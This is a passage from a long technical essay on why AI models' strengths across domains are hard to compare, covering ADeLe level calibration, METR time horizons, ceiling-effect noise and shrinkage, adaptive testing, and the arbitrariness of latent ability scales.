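The rule for choosing questions can also hide uneven ability. Suppose a model's true ability is 6 in formal sciences, such as mathematics, and 1 in natural sciences. It will probably fail a question rated 4 in formal sciences and 3 in natural sciences, because it lacks the scientific knowledge. The method counts this as a failure at level 4 in formal sciences and leaves the question out of the natural-science curve, because the formal-science demand is higher. If half the level 4 questions in formal sciences were like this, the model would get only about half of them right, and its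 measured ability there could come out near 4 instead of 6. The measured gap between the two dimensions would then be about three levels instead of five.

The method treats a question that is level 5 on one dimension and easy on the rest the same as one that is level 5 on every dimension, although the second is surely harder. A specialist fails the second kind and so loses credit in its own speciality, while a model with evenly high abilities has some chance on both.

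### Is level 4 the same in every dimension?

Comparing abilities across dimensions requires a common unit. Zhou and colleagues started with the knowledge rubrics, whose levels correspond roughly to elementary, middle and high school, undergraduate and graduate education. From education statistics, they judged that about one person in 10 can answer a level 2 question, one in 100 a level 3 question and one in 1,000 a level 4 question. They then aimed for the same pattern in the other dimensions, so level 4 in reasoning is supposed to be as rare among people as level 4 in knowledge. ADeLe doesn't depend on which AI models are tested, but its common unit depends on these estimates of how many people can answer questions at each level.

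Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) checked that claim in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*. They gathered questions with known human success rates from five sources, including TIMSS and a reasoning test from the UK Biobank health study, and rated the questions with the ADeLe rubrics. Since none of the sources tested a representative sample of humanity, they used language models to estimate from each result how the whole world population would do. They then measured how much the estimated success rate fell with each extra level. The right-hand column below comes from squaring the figure for one level.

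| Dimension | Fall in success per level | Fall from level 2 to level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32-fold | About 1,000-fold |
| Attention | 17-fold | About 300-fold |
| Rule assumed by ADeLe | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| Knowledge | 5-fold | 26-fold |
| Comprehension | 1.6-fold | 2.6-fold |

If these figures are right, a two-level difference is small in comprehension but enormous in volume, so a model's ADeLe levels can't be compared across dimensions without conversion. Romero and colleagues report that, once the scales are converted to a common one, current AI models are further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities.

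The figures are not very reliable. Each comes from a line fitted to at most five points, one per level, and for comprehension the line explains only 43% of the variation. For modelling other people's minds, the more demanding questions came out easier, probably because there were too few of them.

The estimates of what people can do are another weak point. Romero and colleagues tested the language models by giving them one group's success rate on a question and asking for the success rate of everyone who took the test. On ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, the answers were off by only 3 to 4 percentage points. On TIMSS, they were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true rates was between 0.53 and 0.71. Using each country's own success rate as the estimate, without a language model, gave a similar error of 13 points and a higher correlation of 0.83.

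The problem was greatest for countries outside the English-speaking world. The correlation was about 0.59 in a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, but about 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. The step from a test sample to the whole world can't be checked this way, because nobody has given these questions to a random sample of humanity, so the August 2026 analysis avoided that step and used the TIMSS results as they were.

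### Hours as a common unit

A simpler way to rate a task is to time people doing it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. This is also a logistic curve, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × log₂(horizon / human time)))

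The slope is about 0.6 on METR's software tasks, so each doubling in task length cuts the odds of success by a factor of 1.8. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 65% chance on a one-hour task and a 23% chance on an eight-hour one. Gaps between domains can be expressed as ratios of time, so a model with a horizon of two hours in one domain and one hour in another has a gap of one doubling between them.

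METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the idea to existing benchmarks outside METR's own tasks. It found very uneven horizons among the best models of the time:

| Domain | Time horizon | Time for the horizon to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competition mathematics and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
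| Self-driving (Tesla) | Different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful value | Not applicable |

A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, that put computer use almost two years behind software, although it was improving about as fast. The self-driving result comes from a separate method, so its rate of improvement is easier to compare than its level.

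Hours measure difficulty only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. That link is weak for video questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give it a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, mostly because a question about a long video needs few extra steps. Similarly, the best models did hardly any worse on GPQA Diamond science questions that take people longer, so METR could not measure those models' horizons reliably.

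Even where longer tasks are harder, length is only part of the difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, whereas it would have had a roughly even chance on each if only length mattered. Most of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, so the horizon averages over quite uneven performance even within a fairly narrow field. The ADeLe Team makes a related criticism, that human time is just one of its 18 dimensions and predicts less on its own than the full set does.

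An hour also means different things in different domains, because the task times are based on different groups of people. METR times its own tasks with professionals who have about five years' experience on average and no prior knowledge of the project. For competition mathematics, a METR researcher estimated the times for someone good enough to rank among the top 250 or so contestants in the US. For computer use, the times come from recorded demonstrations. If METR had used the very best mathematics contestants instead, and they needed half as long, every model's horizon in mathematics would halve, although no model's answers had changed. Horizons on those problems double about every three months, so the choice of contestant would change the measured horizon by as much as about three months of progress.

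Rating tasks by how long they take people can also lead to the opposite conclusion from rating them by how few people can do them. A graduate-level chemistry question may take an expert ten minutes, while copying 500 records into a database takes days, although almost anyone can do it. A model that can answer the question but can't copy the records looks very strong on the rarity scale and quite weak on the time scale. Hours are the better unit for judging how much work a model could take over. But a skill scale in hours depends on how quickly people work in each domain, so it carries over the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

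The cross-domain estimates date from July 2025, and the software estimates have since grown a great deal and become less certain. METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. With that much uncertainty, a 50-fold gap between domains would still be detectable, but a twofold gap would not. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days. This is only weak evidence that the scale doesn't depend on the choice of tasks, because the new trend reused the old estimates for the earliest models.

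A set of timed tasks can only measure horizons up to some length, even though time itself has no upper limit. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that the tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

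## How much can be recovered once scores have hit a floor or ceiling?

Every test, including METR's set of timed tasks, has a limit beyond which it can't tell strong models apart. Near that limit, a model's results contain little information about its ability, and no formula can add more. Converting a score to log-odds stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, but it also stretches the random error.

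An extreme score still limits the estimate of ability on one side. If a model's true success rate were 97%, it would have about a 5% chance of getting 100 questions out of 100 right. A perfect score therefore suggests a true rate above 97%, or 3.5 in log-odds, but it doesn't show how far above. If the model scores 100% in mathematics and 50% in coding on equally hard tests, its mathematics ability is probably at least three log-odds units higher. If it scores 100% in both, the results don't show which skill is stronger.

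### The error in a log-odds score

A score of p on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p) / n). To convert a small change in the score to log-odds, we divide it by the slope of the logistic curve, p(1 − p), which gives:

standard error of the log-odds = 1 / √(n × p(1 − p))

Item response theory reaches the same result by adding up the information in each answer.

| Score on 100 questions | Error in percentage points | Error in log-odds | Questions needed for an error of 0.2 |
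|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 90% | 3.0 | 0.33 | 278 |
| 98% | 1.4 | 0.71 | 1,276 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 1.01 | 2,525 |

A model that scores 99% on 100 mathematics questions and 98% on 100 coding questions has a gap of 0.7 log-odds between the two domains, but the standard error of that gap is 1.2. The 99% score has the smaller standard error in percentage points but the larger one in log-odds.

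*a benchmark is a sensor* calculates how precisely a score on FrontierMath Tier 4 determines a model's position on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A score of 50% gives an ECI of 161.6 with an error of 0.75, while a score of 95% gives 176 with an error of 4. The calculation assumes that scores are equally noisy everywhere on the curve, but they vary less near the ends. If the noise shrank as Epoch AI's Bayesian version assumes, the error at 95% would be about 1.7, still more than twice the error at 50%.

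The full index combines many benchmarks, but its uncertainty also grows towards the extremes. In Epoch AI's 2026 data, the 90% interval is 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, 6.4 for Claude Fable 5 and 39 for StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, a small model from 2023. Part of this widening is due to distance from the two anchor models, not to floors and ceilings.

### Noise makes a model look more uneven

Random errors add to the spread between domains. Suppose a model's true abilities in several domains have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the benchmarks are equally hard. Each estimate has an error of 0.8, which is typical of a score of about 98.4% on 100 questions. The errors are unrelated to the true abilities, so their squares add:

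observed spread = √(0.5² + 0.8²) = 0.94

In log-odds, the model looks almost twice as uneven as it is. Even a perfectly even model would have an observed spread of about 0.8. In raw accuracy, the same model's scores would have a standard deviation of only about 1.5 percentage points, so it would look very even. Raw accuracy therefore understates unevenness near the ceiling, while log-odds can overstate it.

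The noise can also create a false trend. When the model's scores are near 50%, the error is 0.2 log-odds and the observed spread is 0.54. If later versions reach 98.4% on the same tests and are just as uneven as before, the observed spread still rises to 0.94.

Subtracting the average squared error from the observed variance corrects for this. Here, 0.89 − 0.64 = 0.25, and the square root is the true spread of 0.5. But the correction can fail for several reasons:

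- **Too few domains.** The observed variance is itself a rough estimate. With five domains and bell-shaped abilities and errors, the corrected variance would be negative about 42% of the time.
- **Uncertain errors.** A model with a true success rate of 98% may score 97% or 99% on 100 questions, and the formula then gives an error of 0.59 or 1.01.
- **Perfect scores.** A model with a true rate of 99% has a 37% chance of getting all 100 questions right, which has no log-odds without an arbitrary cut-off.
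- **Errors that aren't random.** A wrong answer key or a badly estimated difficulty shifts the result for a whole domain, and subtracting sampling error doesn't remove the shift.

Educational testers have studied the same problem when estimating how much ability varies across students. Wu (2005), in *The Role of Plausible Values in Large-Scale Surveys*, simulated 2,000 students whose true abilities had a variance of 1, and repeated each simulation 100 times. The table shows the variance that different methods recovered.

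| Method | 20 questions, well matched | 20 questions, too easy | 3 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 1.46 | 1.66 | 2.35 |
| Maximum likelihood, corrected | 1.13 | 0.89 | Not possible |
| Average of plausible abilities | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Average of plausible abilities, corrected | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Random draw from plausible abilities | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Maximum likelihood, which chooses the ability that makes a student's answers most probable, overstated the variance on all three tests. The correction made the variance too small on the easy test, where the average student's ability was two units above the average question's difficulty. On the three-question test, the results were too noisy to correct reliably. Testing more students doesn't reduce the bias, but asking each student more questions does. Similarly, reducing the bias in an AI model's estimated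 spread across domains takes more questions in each domain.

### Assumptions make a model look more even

The average of plausible abilities comes from a Bayesian method. It starts with a prior, an assumption about which abilities are likely before anyone sees the answers. If the prior is a bell curve around the average ability, the estimate is:

estimate = average + weight × (measured ability − average)

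weight = true variance / (true variance + squared error)

This pull towards the average is called shrinkage. In the example with a true spread of 0.5 and an error of 0.8, the weight is 0.25 / 0.89, or 0.28. A domain measured at two units above the model's average gets an estimate only 0.56 units above it. The spread of the estimates falls to 0.26, about half the true spread.

| Typical score | True spread | Spread in log-odds | Spread after shrinkage |
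|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 98.4% | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.26 |

As the models approach the ceiling, they seem to become more uneven in log-odds but more even after shrinkage, although their true unevenness never changes.

Shrinkage is still useful for estimating a single ability. *A Family of Sequential Item Response Models for Multiple-Choice, Multiple-Attempt Test Items* notes that averages of plausible abilities have a smaller typical error than maximum likelihood estimates, although they are more biased. Shrinkage also leaves the estimates too close to each other.

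Large school surveys avoid the problem by drawing a random value from each student's range of plausible abilities. These draws recovered the right variance in all three of Wu's simulations. Marsman, Maris and colleagues proved in *What can we learn from Plausible Values?* (2016) that the distribution of such draws approaches the true distribution of ability as the number of questions grows.

But the draws don't add information about students at the ceiling. Wu's method assumed that abilities follow a bell curve, as the simulated students' abilities did, so the differences it gave to students with perfect scores came from that assumption. The draws also describe populations better than individuals, since two students with identical answers usually get different values. Testing a single AI model in five domains gives too few abilities to check whether they follow a bell curve.

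Several methods for evaluating AI models include some kind of shrinkage, such as the small penalty on extreme values in the fit by Ho and colleagues. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, raising a model's ability from 4 to 5 raises its expected score by only 1.1 points. Because that difference is so small, even a mild penalty can determine which value the fit produces, unless the model also has scores on harder benchmarks.

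Krumdick and colleagues estimate several abilities per model, but their fitting method favours explanations that rely on one general ability. This makes predictions more stable when a model has answered few questions, but also makes its skills look more alike.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommend pooling results from related domains, so that each domain's estimate draws on the others. They argue that treating each domain separately exaggerates one model's advantage over another in particular domains, and that pooling gives stable estimates even with fewer than 20 results per evaluation. Pooling works well if a model's domains are similar, but it will hide part of a severe weakness in a domain with few questions.

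The current ECI avoids most of this shrinkage for models' abilities. Epoch AI treats all abilities within a very wide range as equally likely at the start, so an extreme model mainly gets a wider interval. A prior still pulls the benchmark slopes towards each other.

### Estimates with little data behind them

Floor effects can distort estimates of benchmark difficulty as well as model ability. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models do well on them, so most of the scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. These difficulty estimates are also very uncertain.

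An invented benchmark shows how uncertain difficulty estimates can be. Two models have abilities of 1 and 2, and the stronger one scores 5%. The table gives the estimated difficulty for different scores by the weaker model.

| Weaker model's score | Estimated slope | Estimated difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.65 | 3.8 |
| 2% | 0.95 | 5.1 |
| 3% | 0.53 | 7.5 |

An increase of one percentage point raises the difficulty by 2.4 units, while a decrease of one point lowers it by only 1.3. Random errors of equal size therefore raise the difficulty more than they lower it, which may partly explain the overestimates.

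Overestimating a benchmark's difficulty makes models look too strong in its domain. If a mathematics benchmark's estimated difficulty is one unit too high, a model that scores 50% on it gets a mathematics ability one unit too high. This error cancels when we compare two models in mathematics, but it distorts each model's gap between mathematics and coding. As stronger models reach the steep part of the curve, their scores should let us correct the difficulty estimate, and estimated abilities would then fall even though no model had changed.

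The August 2026 four-ability version of the ECI has a similar problem at the other end of the scale. Its "Legacy QA" ability is based mainly on eight older question-answering benchmarks. The models tested on these date from mid-2024 or earlier, and most of them already scored around 90%. No frontier model has a result on any of the eight benchmarks.

The fit still estimates a Legacy QA ability for recent models, based largely on the assumption that new releases improve on older ones. It ranks people above the best models on this ability. The researchers consider this an artefact of the missing data, so they left Legacy QA out of their forecasts. A spread calculated across all four abilities would include this artefact as if it were a real weakness of frontier models.

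### Collecting the missing information

The most direct way to solve the ceiling problem is to ask harder questions in the same domain. If a model's ability is four units above a benchmark's difficulty, it scores about 98%, and 100 of the benchmark's questions measure its ability with an error of 0.75 units. If the 100 questions matched the model's level, the error would be 0.2 units. ADeLe would need questions above level 5 to measure the strongest models properly.

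Test designers have to choose between precision and range. A test of 1,000 questions, all with the same difficulty and a slope of 1, measures a model at that level with an error of 0.06 and a model four units stronger with an error of 0.24. Spreading the difficulties evenly over 10 units around the same centre changes these errors to 0.10 and 0.12. The wider test is less precise in the middle, but it will remain useful for longer as models improve.

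A harder test also has to be linked to the old one through models that take both, and some models give a less precise link than others. If a model scores 90% on the old test and 10% on the new one, with 100 questions each, the estimated difference in difficulty has an error of 0.47. Ten such models would reduce the error to about 0.15 if they were equally good at the skills in both tests. With a stronger model that scores 99% on the old test and 50% on the new one, the error is 1.0.

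Running old tests on new models can also replace assumptions with data, as the four-ability index paper suggests for Legacy QA. If frontier models scored 90% on those tests, we would get reasonably precise estimates of their abilities. Scores of 100% would set only a lower limit, but that might be enough to show that people's apparent lead is false.

### How accurate adaptive tests are for AI models

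In *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 38 models adaptively, picking each question based on the model's earlier answers. They drew the questions from a private bank of 2,815 multiple-choice items for a Chinese medical student exam. More than 40,000 students had already answered the questions, so the researchers had reliable estimates of how hard each one was.

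Each model answered the whole bank and also took an adaptive test, which stopped when the standard error fell to about 0.3. The adaptive test needed 37 questions on average, and its ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full bank. The average time per model fell from almost seven hours to about eight minutes.

The adaptive test also ranked all 38 models in the same order as the full bank, which is closer agreement than would be expected from a test with an error of 0.3. Four of the models had full-bank abilities of 0.97 or 0.98, for example, so repeating the test would probably change the order of some models with similar abilities.

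Adaptive testing didn't remove the ceiling, because the bank had no questions hard enough for the best models. The hardest question had a difficulty of 1.44, while OpenAI's o1 had an ability of 2.25. As a result, o1 got about 90% of its questions right and needed 73 questions, compared with 23 for some weaker models. Ability estimates for the seven strongest models were all 0.12 to 0.26 units higher on the adaptive test than on the full bank, so the errors at the top ran in the same direction.

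Adapting the questions to each model still helped. In Zheng and colleagues' simulations, 58 adaptive questions gave the same precision as 89 random ones. For the real models, random tests as long as the adaptive ones underestimated the strongest models and ranked o1 third instead of first. Krumdick and colleagues also found that adaptive questions improved predictions on new tasks, except with the largest numbers of questions.

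Raw percentages from adaptive tests are hard to interpret because each model answers different questions. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, warns that the chosen questions may no longer represent the full benchmark. Reliable scores then require a suitable correction and, for some methods, good data from earlier models, which a new benchmark in a fast-moving domain often lacks.

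Comparing a model's skill across domains also takes more precision than ranking models that are far apart. If separate adaptive tests in mathematics and coding each have a standard error of 0.3, the gap between the two scores has a standard error of 0.42, so only gaps larger than about 0.8 can be clearly distinguished from chance. Halving that error would take roughly four times as many questions in each domain, and the questions would have to be hard enough that the model gets a substantial share of them wrong.

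## Are equal steps on a latent scale equal amounts of skill?

Any measure of the gap between two domains depends on whether the step from 1 to 2 on the latent scale is as much skill as the step from 4 to 5. More and harder questions make an ability estimate more precise, but they don't show whether the steps are equal.

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, and under the logistic curve a ten-point gain always multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope. Epoch AI adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. For example, every five points roughly doubles METR's time horizon, so each equal step on the index adds more hours than the last.

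People's impressions of new models don't always match the index. In an analysis going back to 2019, Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 about 0.6 units above GPT-3 and GPT-5 about 1.0 above GPT-4, yet many people had found the second jump less impressive. The researchers suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the jump feel smaller, or that their estimates for early models are unreliable because the data are sparse.

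### How the curve sets the size of the steps

Gregory Lewis (2026) explains the mismatch differently in *General capability*, an EA Forum post. He argues that the assumed curve determines the size of each step, so there is no reason to expect that size to match people's impressions or any true amount of capability.

An invented example shows how this affects unevenness. Suppose a model has an ability of 1 in coding and 2 in mathematics, its successor has 3 and 5, and the two domains already share a zero and a unit. The table gives the gap between the domains on the original scale and on two others that keep all the abilities in the same order.

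| Scale | Older model's gap | Newer model's gap | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | Widens |
| Abilities raised to the power 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.23 | No change |
| Natural logarithm of ability | 0.69 | 0.51 | Narrows |

We can't tell from the scores which scale is right, because changing the abilities and the benchmark curves together can leave the expected scores the same. On the original scale, a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1 has expected scores of 27%, 50% and 73% at abilities of 1, 2 and 3. The logarithmic scale gives the same expected scores, but the curve is lopsided, because the rise from 27% to 50% takes 0.69 units and the rise from 50% to 73% takes 0.41. A benchmark with a difficulty of 5 and the same original slope becomes steeper, rising from 27% to 73% in 0.41 units, compared with 1.10 for the first benchmark.

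The original scale is preferable only if we assume that every benchmark has a logistic curve and that these curves differ only in position and steepness. The data then determine the intervals up to the choice of zero and unit, whereas without the assumption they determine only the order of the models. Lewis sees little reason for the assumption, since it requires chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks to have the same form of relationship between score and general capability.

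Ho and colleagues' comparison of curve shapes supports part of this objection. A straight line that stops at 0% and 100% predicted hidden scores as well as the logistic curve did, though the logistic curve had a slightly better AIC, a standard measure of overall fit. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% is one unit and going from 73% to 96% is 2.2 units, but on the straight line the two gains are equal. Suppose a model improves from 50% to 73% in coding and from 73% to 96% in mathematics, on equally hard tests. The gap between its abilities in the two domains roughly doubles under the logistic curve but stays the same under the straight line.

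Lewis considers using one curve for all benchmarks a fairly minor problem for broad trends. He replaced each model's ECI with its rank, which removes all information about the size of the gaps, and the ranks correlated with ECI at about 0.97. A chart of ranks over time therefore looks much like a chart of the index. But a high correlation with rank doesn't show that the gaps are the right size. If ten models have abilities of 1 through 10, the logarithms of those abilities correlate with the models' ranks at 0.95, even though the step from 1 to 2 is more than six times as large as the step from 9 to 10 on the logarithmic scale.

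Rank would also be a poor measure of progress, because it depends on how often developers release models. Lewis imagines a developer with a much stronger model in reserve. Releasing that model directly would raise the top rank by one, while reaching the same capability through 100 small upgrades, each released separately, would raise it by 100.

Lewis accepts that people can rank some gaps by size without a unit. Most would agree, for example, that the United States differs more from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is. He also accepts that capability is closer to linear in the ECI than in an absurd transformation such as the ECI raised to the power 250. But he thinks claims about rates of progress need much more than this. For unevenness, such comparisons let us say that a very large gap exceeds a very small one, but not that it is three times as large.

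Commenters on the post mostly accepted the argument. One wrote that nearly everyone who works on these measures agrees with it. Another pointed out that even temperature has no obviously correct scale, since the step from 10 to 100 kelvin could count as equal to the step from 100 to 1,000. On this view, a scale is justified if it predicts outcomes people care about, and researchers should keep checking whether it does. This is a reasonable defence of the ECI as a predictor, but it means dropping the claim that equal steps are equal amounts of skill.

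### Benchmarks designed around current models

Even if every benchmark had a logistic curve, the choice of benchmarks could distort the scale, because designers want tests that separate the models of their day. Lizka Vaintrob (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, describes benchmark scores as warped projections of capability, which stretch some regions and compress others depending on the tasks chosen. A 20-point jump on a 300-problem mathematics benchmark means 60 more problems solved, which might reflect a broad advance in mathematics or one new skill that makes 60 similar problems solvable.

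Vaintrob doubts that combining many benchmarks cancels the warping, because the benchmarks share biases. Twenty benchmarks that show the same trend may amount to only about three independent pieces of evidence.

The dispute over whether AI progress accelerated in 2024 is a test case. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.35 units a year before about April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. Their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated datasets that had none, so they recommend using it only to prompt further investigation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index built from mathematics benchmarks. Models that reason at length before answering had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The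 fourth measure, an index based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

Lewis suspects that the tests produced some of the speed-up. Many benchmarks released since 2024 test multi-step reasoning, which the new models were trained to do. In Epoch AI's data, these benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones. If the new tests gave reasoning more weight on the scale, models especially good at it would rise faster on the general index, even if their other skills improved at the old rate. Progress on WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope, did not accelerate, which fits this explanation.

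It also fits other explanations. Epoch AI notes that WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, that developers haven't focused on these conditions in training, and that there is only about a year of earlier data. Lewis calls his case far from conclusive because the newer benchmarks may really separate models more sharply, in which case the fit handles them correctly. Older benchmarks may also look shallow because most of the models tested on them score near the floor or ceiling.

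A compressed scale would also produce steeper slopes on harder benchmarks, as in the logarithmic example. Making all benchmarks about equally steep would require stretching the top of the index, which would widen the gaps between recent models. The scores give no reason to prefer either scale.

A commenter proposed refitting the index with other curves, or scoring each model only on benchmarks older than the model. Lewis expects the acceleration to remain with other curves and to shrink only slightly with older benchmarks. If the acceleration failed either test, he would take that as strong evidence against it, but passing would be weak evidence for it, because both tests still assume that all benchmarks share a curve.

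### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

An earlier dispute was about the same issue. In 2022, researchers reported that some abilities were absent in small language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the choice of metric produced most of these jumps. When they marked GPT-3 models' arithmetic answers as entirely right or wrong, accuracy stayed near zero and then rose sharply with model size, but the same models improved smoothly when scored by how far each answer was from the correct one.

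Steady progress on the steps of a task can produce a rapid rise in success on the whole task. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must be right, and each step succeeds independently. As the chance of getting each step right rises from 80% to 90%, 95% and 99%, the chance of completing the task rises from 11% to 35%, 60% and 90%.

This explained many of the early examples, but it didn't show that all sudden change is an illusion. For many purposes, the all-or-nothing score matters most, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that, on some tasks, models perform no better than guessing until their error at predicting text falls below a threshold, even when measured with smooth metrics. The one-off jump that Epoch AI found for reasoning models appears on scales that combine many tests, so a single harsh marking rule can't account for it.

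Lewis's objection applies to both sides. Calling an improvement sudden means comparing the size of one step with the size of others, so a change of scale can make a gradual improvement look abrupt or an abrupt one look gradual. Rescaling can't change which models can do a task reliably, or when the first of them appeared.

### The same problem in memory research and schools

Psychologists have faced the same problem in measuring memory. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, considered experiments that measure how often people recall something after a short delay and a long one, under two learning conditions. A larger drop in recall in one condition does not show that people lose information from memory faster in that condition, because the curve linking recall to stored information is unknown.

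Loftus used four possible curves to convert one set of results into amounts of stored information. With two of the curves, stored information declined faster in the same condition as the raw results did. With a third, it declined equally in both conditions, and with the fourth, it declined faster in the other condition. If we know only that the curve rises, we can interpret such differences only when the order of the conditions changes, which is known as a crossover. Knowing that the curve is S-shaped doesn't help, because it bends upwards in some parts and downwards in others. With AI benchmarks, researchers avoid this limit only by assuming an exact shape for the curve, the logistic.

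Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate the problem with a 100-kilometre drive. Going from 40 to 50 km/h and going from 60 to 70 km/h are equal increases in speed, but the first saves 30 minutes and the second about 14. They show that the problem also arises with reaction times, not just with scores near a floor or ceiling. A standard model of decision-making implies that going from 350 to 300 milliseconds is a much bigger improvement than going from 650 to 600. They found that psychologists were still largely unaware of the issue 33 years after Loftus's paper.

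With at least three models and three benchmarks, we can learn a little more from the order of the scores. The table adapts an example from Loftus to AI model scores.

| Model | Hard benchmark | Medium benchmark | Easy benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Middle | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Weak | 10% | 35% | 55% |

Suppose that every score depends only on ability minus difficulty, through one rising curve of unknown shape. The strong model's 70% on the medium benchmark is higher than the middle model's 65% on the easy one, so the ability gap between those models is larger than the difficulty gap between those benchmarks. Similarly, the middle model's 45% on the hard benchmark is higher than the weak model's 35% on the medium one. Together, these results imply that the strong model should score higher on the hard benchmark than the weak model does on the easy one. It scores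 lower, 50% against 55%, so no rising curve can fit these scores with a single ability for each model. If the weak model had scored 40% on the easy benchmark, the scores would have passed this test.

The test allows any curve but requires all benchmarks to share it, including its slope. The ECI lets slopes differ, so a failed test wouldn't be evidence against it. Random error can also make the test fail. *The monotonic linear model* (2024) returns to Loftus's distinction and examines how to test whether a change of scale could remove an interaction.

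School test scores raise the same problem in a form closer to the question of whether AI skills are evening out. Bond and Lang's *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3* (2013) examines how the reading gap between black and white American children changes from the start of kindergarten to third grade. Plausible rescalings that kept every child's score in the same order reversed the growth of the gap in one large survey and greatly reduced that growth in another. Bond and Lang concluded that if a scale only has to preserve order, the data are compatible with a gap that starts small and declines as well as with one that starts at zero and grows.

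*The Black-White Education-Scaled Test Score Gap in Grades K-7* ties the scale to something outside the test. It replaces each score with the average amount of education that children with that score went on to complete. If children who score 20, 30 and 40 go on to complete 12, 12.5 and 15 years on average, the step from 30 to 40 counts five times as much as the step from 20 to 30. On this scale, the Black-White gap seemed to grow rapidly before correction for measurement error, but after correction it was large and roughly constant from kindergarten to seventh grade.

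An outcome-based scale for AI might use the money or working time a model saves. Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad option, because their units matter in their own right. They would still depend on how people use models, not just on skill. Meaningful units also don't make trends safe to extrapolate. One commenter on his post noted that Anthropic's revenue, if its trend continued, would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

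### What no rescaling can change

When each of two models is ahead in one domain, no rescaling that keeps the models in order can reverse either lead, whether it changes a domain's zero or unit or applies a different rule to each domain. In OpenAI's September comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 5 on FrontierMath Tier 4 but lost to it on ARC-AGI-3, so on any such scale Sol is stronger on FrontierMath, relative to ARC-AGI-3, than Opus 5 is.

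The result still depends on the choice of benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol was also slightly ahead on ARC-AGI-2, so there is no reversal with that test, and rescaling the scores could make either model appear to lean more towards mathematics. Reversals can also occur within a domain. Vaintrob describes two Gemini 3 models, one of which solved roughly 60% of FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3 and 5% of Tier 4, while the other solved roughly 40% and 20%. Both sets are mathematics, so a reversal shows a difference between two tests, and a separate argument is needed that the tests represent different skills. A reversal based on small leads may also be chance.

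Changes over time in the gap between a model's skills are harder to determine. Suppose one rule rescales both domains, as in the logarithmic example. The gap has certainly widened if the stronger skill improved and the weaker one didn't. It has certainly narrowed if the weaker skill improved without overtaking the stronger one and the stronger one didn't improve. If both improved and the newer model's weaker skill is still below its stronger one, the gap has widened under some rescalings and narrowed under others.

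New models usually improve in both domains, so most claims that AI is becoming more even or less even fall into the uncertain case. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol in both mathematics and business workflows, and the gap between the two domains narrowed in percentage points but widened in log-odds. Gemini 3 Pro also improved on both tests, and its gap was smaller than its predecessor's on every scale applied so far, but a scale that stretched the region near 100% strongly enough would show a wider gap.

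Educational researchers have developed statistics that stay the same under any order-preserving change to the score scale. One example is the chance that a randomly chosen member of one group outscores a randomly chosen member of another. *Metric-Free Measures of Test Score Trends and Gaps with Policy-Relevant Examples* (Ho and Haertel, 2006) and *A Nonparametric Framework for Comparing Trends and Gaps Across Tests* (Andrew Ho, 2009) use such statistics to compare whole distributions of scores. (Andrew Ho is not the Ho of the Epoch AI paper.)

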